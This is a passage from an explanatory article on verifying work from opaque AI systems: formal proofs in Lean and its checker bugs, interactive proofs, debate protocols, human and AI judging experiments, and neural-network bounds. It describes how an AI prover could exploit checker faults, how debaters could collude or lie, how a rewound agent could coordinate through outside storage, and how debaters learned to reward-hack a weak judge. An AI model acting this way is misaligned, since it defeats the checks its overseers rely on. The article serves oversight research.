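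Those figures are from September 2025, and AI systems have since helped with much larger projects. Lean's developers describe one by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who used Claude to verify a component that checks programs written in Move, a language for financial contracts. He produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did much of the routine work, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents have helped prove correct more than 52 instructions of the Ethereum virtual machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The project has about 1.8 million lines of Lean.

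A low success rate is less of a problem with a sound checker than with an unreliable one. If a model succeeds on a task one time in four, 20 independent attempts give it a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. The sound checker rejects the failures, so they waste only computing time. But attempts at a hard task often fail for the same reason, so extra attempts may help less than this calculation suggests.

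### lean-zip

lean-zip, a Lean version of the data-compression library zlib, is a good example of what a proof about software covers. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, created it with the coding agent Claude Code between February and April 2026. According to CC, this took about 660 sessions.

One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that if it compresses any input smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression setting, and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data. Testing could not establish this, because there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

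The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that compression makes the data smaller. It would also hold if the compressor and the decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression method, and Lean's developers report that lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite.

In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 test files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

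The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults outside the proofs. One was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files. The parser did not check the size stated in a file's header against the file's real size, so a small file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs covered compression and decompression but not the archive parser.

The other fault was a buffer overflow in the Lean *runtime*, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs when it runs. A buffer overflow allows a program to write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the programmer published his findings.

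After 105 million runs without a failure, a fault that affected one run in 35 million would have appeared with a probability of about 95%. That result applies to future inputs only if they resemble the fuzzers' inputs. The theorem covers every input below the size limit, but it assumes that the runtime is sound, and the fuzzing showed that it was not. Similarly, an earlier study of CompCert, the verified compiler described at the start, found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end.

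### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base of a formal proof begins with the statement and the definitions it uses. If a definition is wrong, the kernel can certify a theorem that doesn't mean what readers think.

The next layer is the *axioms*, the statements that a proof assumes without proving them. Lean has three standard ones. Lean's *Axioms* warns that a false axiom, or several that contradict each other, would undermine any proof that relied on them. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, suggests that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

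Lean's *front end* turns the text that people write into terms the kernel can check. In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were false because of a fault in the front end of an old version of Lean. A participant in the discussion Rute started noted that listing the axioms would have exposed the false proofs. Because users can extend the front end, untrusted code in a proof file can change how Lean interprets a statement, or attack the computer.

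The next layer is the kernel. People have to trust its logic, the code that implements it, and the software it runs on. The official kernel uses the Lean runtime and, for very large numbers, usually a library called GMP. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results.

Some proofs save time by running compiled code and trusting its answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security firm obtained a false proof of the theorem in Lean, using a function whose compiled version did not always agree with its logical definition. The kernel was sound in this case, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed a memory error within about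 three hours of the report and the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days after it.

People who run a verified program must also trust the compiler that translates it into machine code, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

People found several faults in these layers during 2026.

| Layer | Found by | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime: memory allocation | A Claude agent testing lean-zip | Fix submitted to Lean |
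| Kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean 4.32.1, July |
| Kernel | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Lean 4.32.2, July |
| Compiled code of one function | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Lean 4.34.0, September |
| Kernel (two faults) and runtime (one) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Lean 4.34.0, September |

AI systems contributed to all of these discoveries, which helps the maintainers of proof checkers repair faults that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But an AI system that can find such a fault might also exploit one when it has to produce a proof. Lean's developers say that Selsam's three faults all need a deliberately constructed input. Such faults matter little to a mathematician checking her own work, but they do matter to someone who receives proofs from an opaque system.

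### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. But the disproof was false. It relied on a missing check in the part of Lean's kernel that handles certain data types.

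Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound checker should accept, and reported the fault on 28 July. This helps tell a faulty checker from a surprising theorem, because a proof of "False" can't be a discovery about numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Lean's developers submitted a fix within an hour. They released the repaired version, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the same day.

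The developers then looked for related problems. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released in August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two, including the Collatz repair, fixed faults that could have let a false proof through *comparator*, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, if it was used without an external checker. Another fixed the fault Hulin had found. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that comparator was not vulnerable to Hulin's fault, because exploiting it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel.

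#### Why the second checker failed

Nanoda's fault was unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. The false disproof exploited both faults, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Kumar thought the timing was probably a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

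Two independent checkers protect much better against accidental errors than against a prover that searches for faults. If such a prover needs 1,000 hours to find a usable fault in each checker, it can find faults in both in about 2,000 hours. If it can exploit both faults in the same proof, the second checker has only doubled its work.

Checkers can also share faults. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Nanoda caught false proofs based on one of the two kernel faults Selsam found, but accepted one based on the other. Lean4lean probably did not have that second fault. The runtime fault Selsam found did not affect kernels built without the Lean runtime. Using several checkers therefore helps most when different people have written them, with different designs and in different languages.

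Lean's developers run a public collection of tests for kernels. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which tests for the Collatz fault, 15 of 19 programs correctly reject the faulty input. An old version of the official kernel and a program called "parse-only" accept it, and the other two gave no verdict. Such tests prevent old faults from returning but are less useful for finding new ones. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where developers have not tested properly because they never considered the possible error.

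Paulson notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusual in having them. A proof that has passed several up-to-date checkers is still much stronger evidence than an argument that only looks convincing, but the chance of error is not zero.

### Accepting a proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It treats unreviewed proofs from AI systems as malicious. This is a sensible precaution because training can easily teach a system to exploit a checker's errors.

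Lean offers a series of increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Missing steps in the theorem's own proof | Gaps in other theorems it relies on |
| List of axioms | Incomplete proofs and added assumptions anywhere in the argument | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Hostile code that attacks the computer or changes how Lean reads the statement |
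| comparator | Hostile code, or a proof of a different statement | Faults in the official kernel |
| comparator with external checkers | Faults that the external checkers do not share | Shared faults, combined faults or a wrong statement |

A newer edition of the Lean Language Reference recommends the last of these for high-risk cases, and it includes "unaligned AI" among them. A person who receives an important proof from an opaque system can use the following procedure:

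1. Read the statement and every definition it depends on.
2. List the axioms.
3. Recheck the proof in isolation, with independent checkers.
4. List what the theorem omits.

The safest way to carry out the first step is to write the statement before asking for a proof and keep it in a file the AI system can't change. How much a person has to read depends much more on the statement than on the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in minutes even though the proof has 13 million lines. A statement in a specialised field may depend on dozens of definitions. In the discussion Rute started, Timothy Chow argued that matching a formal statement to a minor result in a new paper is considerably harder than matching one to a famous conjecture, even when the paper's author cooperates.

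For the second step, Lean has a command that lists all the axioms a theorem uses, including those used by the theorems it depends on. The list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms, propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. If it contains sorryAx, some part of the proof is incomplete. If the list shows that the proof relies on compiled code, the user can ask for one that doesn't. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and the theorem holds only if that assumption is acceptable.

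The user should carry out the third step on a computer, or a sealed-off part of one, that the untrusted files can't damage. Comparator takes the trusted statement, the proposed proof and a list of permitted axioms. It builds the proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem matches the requested one and has the kernel recheck every step. The user should enable at least one external checker and update all the checkers first, because an old version of nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof. If two checkers disagree, she should reject the proof until someone finds out why.

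Comparator and its sandbox are themselves part of the trusted base. The tool's developers cautioned, in a description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, that nobody had independently tested how well it resists malicious inputs.

For software, the list in the fourth step should include every part of the program and every kind of behaviour that the theorems don't cover, such as running time and memory use. For lean-zip, the list would have included the archive parser, where the agent later found a fault. It would also have included the runtime, which had a buffer overflow that a proof about lean-zip's source code could not have revealed. Anyone planning to run a verified program should therefore also test the compiled version, starting with the parts that the proofs don't cover.

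## Questioning the system where no formal specification exists

A proof checker can test only statements written in a formal language, and for many requests nobody can write such a statement. Whether a contract is safe to sign, for example, depends on how people would judge its clauses. People can still question the opaque system about these requests, and the theory of interactive proofs helps show when its answers should convince them.

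### The sum-check protocol

An *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks partly random questions, then accepts or rejects. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition, which requires completeness and limits the soundness error however the prover behaves. An NP certificate is the simplest case, with one message and no questions.

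The sum-check protocol shows how the random questions help. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = xy + 2x add up to 5 over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3. Both parties work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover sends the polynomial 5X. This should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum over y with x left open.
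2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 0 + 5 = 5, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. Since 5 × 7 = 35, the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35.
3. The prover sends 7Y + 14, which should equal g(7, Y).
4. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1 and gets 14 + 21 = 35, as required. It picks another random number, say 10, for which 7Y + 14 gives 84.
5. The verifier works out g(7, 10) from the formula. It gets 70 + 14 = 84 and accepts.

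Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. If it sends 5X, the verifier rejects the claim because 0 + 5 is not 6. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 6X. Both are straight lines, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, here X = 0. The false claim passes this round only if the verifier picks 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101.

If the verifier picks 7 instead, the prover must defend a total of 42 (6 × 7), but the true total is 35. The prover needs another false line, such as 14Y + 14. Its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 42 (14 + 28), but it agrees with the true line only at Y = 0. When the verifier picks 10, the false line gives 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The verifier's own calculation gives 84, so it rejects.

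A lying prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the parties repeat the protocol three times with fresh random numbers, this falls to about 1 in 129,000. An honest prover still passes every time, though it has to do more work.

The verifier could add four numbers without a protocol, but a similar function of 30 variables has more than a billion inputs to sum over. With the protocol, the verifier would still need only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the function. The verifier should use a prime much larger than 101, because a dishonest prover has a chance to escape detection in every round.

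Methods like this one extend well beyond NP. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, but the prover may need an enormous amount of time. Later researchers developed *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover does polynomial work and the verifier does far less.

#### Models trained to prove their answers

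A neural network can learn to act as the prover, as in the self-proving models of Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. One of their test problems was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can support it with the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. By the equation, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger.

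The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability no matter how the model behaves, but the model's success rate in proving right answers is only an average over typical inputs. These models also work only for problems that already have an interactive proof.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier computes g(7, 10), although the claim was only about inputs of 0 and 1. It can do this because it has a formula for g. Suppose g instead recorded whether a lawyer would approve a contract, with x and y showing whether each of two optional clauses is included (1) or not (0). The lawyer can assess all four versions of the contract, but no version has x equal to 7.

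Theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle. A proof system *relativises* if its guarantees still hold when the computation can consult any oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativise. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argue that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, where the right answer often depends on human judgement, a database or an experiment.

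### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way around this problem. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge decides between them.

Suppose two AI systems are asked how many of a contract's 1,024 clauses favour the buyer. The judge can assess any one clause but has no time to read them all. System A's count is 600 and system B's is 590.

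1. A divides its total between the two halves of the contract, say 310 and 290. The judge checks only that these add up to 600.
2. B chooses a half whose figure it disputes, and A divides that figure in the same way.
3. After ten divisions a single clause is left. The judge reads it and decides whether A has counted it correctly.

If A's total is wrong, at least one figure is wrong at every division, so an honest B can keep choosing a wrong one until the judge reads a clause that A has miscounted. If A's total is right and A reports the true figures, B can only lead the judge to a clause that A has counted correctly. The judge reads one clause instead of 1,024, and it is a real clause, so human judgement can serve as the oracle.

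Irving and colleagues proved that debate between systems with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativise. Chen and colleagues point out that it assumes the two systems have an incentive to oppose each other, they are equally capable, and one of them tells the truth. If B cooperates with A, B can choose a half that A has counted correctly, and the judge will accept a wrong total. Irving and colleagues recognised that their proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true for every question.

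Because real AI systems don't have unlimited computing power, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more. The contract example has this property, because an honest B only has to assess the 1,024 clauses. One debater still has to be honest, and the task must break down into steps that an efficient debater can carry out.

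#### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. It can do this without knowing which range contains the factor. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so one of the 1,000 assertions must be false. But it cannot factor the number, so it can only guess which one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

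Here the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions offer no such shortcut. Beth Barnes called this difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because a correct long argument looks the same.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. An honest estimator could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, while giving the conclusion almost no chance of being true. The prover gains nothing by disputing these estimates unless it knows where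 the factor is.

This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. A correct argument with 1,000 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong may not be stable, so an honest prover would need to find a more stable one.

### Proofs from a single prover

People who doubt one AI system have little reason to trust a second one built in the same way. But a single prover cannot do everything that a debate between two can. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover protocol lets a verifier efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the kind of computation used in the proof with an example from drug discovery. Each row of a huge table is a candidate molecule, each column is a laboratory test,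 and the prover claims that some molecule passes every test.

Suppose there are 20 tests and the prover names a molecule that passes 19 of them. A verifier who repeats 5 tests at random has a 25% chance of repeating the one the molecule fails. The theorem treats the test results as independent random bits, so the verifier can't infer that result from the others. The verifier has to repeat nearly all the tests, which is as much work as the original computation. In a debate, an honest opponent would name the failed test.

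By the theorem, no method works for every oracle, but some methods may still work under further conditions. Real test results are also less random than the theorem assumes, since similar molecules often behave alike.

#### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues found protocols for computations that are *robust*. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their most economical protocol for such computations works as follows:

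1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so it cannot change the record later without being caught.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that it has a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
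4. The verifier puts those questions to the real oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because otherwise a robust computation would have given the right output. For ε = 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers. The chance that it misses every wrong one is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and three independent runs reduce this to about 0.2%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the task, so 200 per run are enough whether the computation uses 10,000 judgements or 10 million.

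The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against any prover, but the verifier must do more work.

Another of their protocols needs no robustness and queries the oracle only once. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, so that checking a random point exposes a lie, as in sum-check. A standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, though computing its value at a random point generally requires reading the whole database. No comparable method exists when the oracle is a person.

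Chiesa and colleagues show that signatures can replace robustness. If a laboratory signs each test result, the verifier can check the signatures instead of repeating the tests, and this works for every computation that uses an oracle. The molecule can also be kept secret from the verifier, which the paper proves is impossible in general without signatures. However, the verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. Signatures also save less human effort than the robust protocol, where an AI system could fill in the record with its own predictions of what people would say, and people would answer only the sampled questions. With signatures, a person has to answer every question and sign each answer.

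#### Rewinding the prover

Software, unlike a human witness, can be returned to an earlier state. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check robust computations without cryptography. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI system after it has worked out its proof, asks for one small part of the proof, restores the snapshot, and asks for another part. The restored system has no record of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it, and the verifier can treat the answers as parts of a document written in advance.

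The guarantee holds only if restoring the snapshot erases everything. A system that can leave a note in a file, on a server or with another AI system can coordinate its answers, so anyone using this method on an AI agent would first have to cut off its access to outside storage.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small network trained to guess a digit from six of its pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of the guesses were a given digit. For the largest computation, with about 67 million guesses, the verifier queried the oracle only 80 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, but the prover took about 59 times as long.

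The number of queries was low because the computations were very robust. Typically, about 31% of the guesses would have had to change to alter a result. If changing 1% of them could alter it, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries. Guan and colleagues had also chosen images that gave robust results, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. A prover becomes useful when the computation does more than take a majority of the answers, such as when earlier answers determine later questions.

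#### One decisive fact

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement. People make mistakes, so an answer that changes with a few of their judgements wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority view.

Whether this is fair depends on the question. If 590 of the 1,024 clauses favour the buyer, the answer to "Do more than half of the clauses favour the buyer?" is yes, and it stays yes if any 77 judgements are changed. This computation is about 7.5% robust, and the protocol needs 27 judgements per run. Surveys, averages and overall ratings are often similarly robust.

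The question "Is the contract safe for the buyer to sign?" is different because a single clause can decide the answer, such as one that lets the seller keep the money without delivering anything. A verifier who checks 200 clauses at random will miss that clause about four times in five. Asking five people about every clause and taking the majority answer protects against their mistakes, but the prover can still reverse the verdict by falsifying three of the 5,120 answers, an even smaller share than one in 1,024.

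Many safety questions have this form, because a single defect can cause an accident. To answer them, people need either to check everything or to have something, such as an honest opponent, that points them to the defect.

Single-prover protocols and the theory of debate also need a description of the computation. Someone must be able to say which small judgements lead to the answer and how to combine them, even if making all those judgements would take too long. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which nobody knows how to do the task, which is often why people consult an opaque system.

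### Checkers who make mistakes

All these protocols assume that the oracle gives the same answer each time and that the verifier makes no errors. Suppose an AI system honestly predicts a reviewer's judgements, but she disagrees with 1% of the predictions when she checks them. If she samples 200, they will all match only 13% of the time, so she will usually find at least one mismatch and reject a correct result.

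*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for such errors. In its protocol, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, checks each reply, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person multiplies these bounds over successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then no higher than 5%, even if the model adapts its replies.

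A true claim can be rejected in any round, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. The guaranteed chance of accepting it is the chance that neither fails in a given round, multiplied across all the rounds. More rounds therefore protect against false claims but make true claims less likely to pass.

Multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices, shows when this works well. Suppose a model claims that

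(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 51),

where the slash separates the rows. The last number should be 50. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the person can use a test invented by Rūsiņš Freivalds. She picks a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies the second matrix by it and then the first matrix by the result, and compares this with the claimed product times the same column. With the column (1, 1) she gets (41, 93) from the two matrices and (41, 94) from the claimed product, which exposes the error. With (1, 0) she gets (19, 43) both times and misses it. For any wrong product, the test finds a discrepancy at least half the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, it takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

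Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one direct multiplication that takes the same total effort. They assume the person gets the multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each test right about 99% of the time.

| Method | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds tests | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

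Only the five tests meet targets of 5% and 90%, but the reliability figures are assumed, not measured. If the long multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets.

Random checks work badly when a single fault is hidden in a long list. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as never booking a speaker in two rooms at once. She checks one requirement at random each time, and each check is right 98% of the time. To limit the chance of accepting a schedule with one fault to 5%, she would need 305 checks in a row to find no fault. She would then be guaranteed only a 0.2% chance of accepting a perfect schedule. She would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

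The organiser can also follow up anything that looks suspicious without losing the guarantee, as long as a known share of her questions remains random. She will need to ask more questions if she does. She can't count replies to "Are you sure?" as evidence, because nobody knows how often the system would stand by a false claim when asked that. Nobody knows this for most questions about law, medicine or strategy either, which is why researchers also test debate by experiment.

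### Experiments with debate

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate often helped because the debaters quoted the relevant passages. When judges could see the same information as the debaters, the benefit was smaller or disappeared.

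#### Human judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

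Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so the rise isn't evidence of a real effect.

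Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Adding AI judges did not significantly help. When copies of the same model deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

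#### AI judges and the capability gap

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when a critic helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In consultancy, a stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In debate, another copy of the stronger model also said whether it agreed and why, before the judge decided. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score over consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

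| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern. The Qwen pair had a gap of 8.5 points and a gain of 14, which fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt, while a pair with a gap of 8.7 points gained almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions separated the pairs. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of just summarising it. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

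Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, because the critic gave judges something definite to check, such as an input on which a program failed. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For tasks like these, people can get most of the benefit from a single critique, which takes less work than a full debate.

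Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested how well a system can oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate and detecting hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill ratings, the overseer was most likely to succeed at debate, but in every game its chance of success fell as the other system became stronger. The study also considered chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. This keeps each gap small, but errors accumulate. If each link works 90% of the time, a chain of five works only 59% of the time.

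Training against a judge brings back the problem of reward hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

#### Testing a critic before relying on it

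The conditions found by Elasky and colleagues suggest a test that people can run before they use a critic:

1. Collect questions of the intended kind whose answers are known, with both right and wrong proposed answers.
2. Measure how well the judge sorts them alone, how well the critic sorts them, and how well the judge does with the critic's help.
3. Include some confident critiques that are false, and see whether the judge checks them.

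The sample has to be large enough. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, so it can't show that a critic is 3 points better than the judge. With 1,000 questions, the uncertainty is about 2.5 points.

If the judge accepts false critiques as readily as true ones, the critic is persuading the judge without adding evidence. It is also a warning sign if the judge becomes more confident after a debate but no more accurate. Passing a test on questions with known answers is weaker evidence when the real questions are harder. Elasky and colleagues have not shown that their results extend to subjects where no computer can check the answer.

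## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Someone who has a copy of a neural network can prove facts about every answer it would give to a whole range of inputs, rather than only questioning it. A trained network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so a program can calculate limits on the result even if nobody can interpret the numbers involved.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving properties of a neural network, because it concerns methods that must work for every program. A network usually has far too many possible inputs to try one by one, so verifiers analyze whole sets of inputs at once.

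### Bounds on a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output, y, must never exceed 1.5. The network has two hidden units, which calculate

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The function ReLU, which many networks use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

*Interval bound propagation* calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

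1. x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. y is highest when h₁ is highest and h₂ is lowest, which gives 2 − 0 = 2. It is lowest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest, which gives 0 − 2 = −2.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the general rule for bounding a layer's outputs. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

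These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The output is always between 0 and 1, because y rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then falls. For y to reach 2, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second. The method allows this impossible combination because it doesn't account for both units having the same inputs.

The error in interval bounds grows quickly in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used these bounds in parts of some networks with 256 units per layer and compared the results with those of a tighter method. The bounds differed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

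*Branching* tightens the bounds by dividing the inputs into smaller boxes and repeating the calculation for each.

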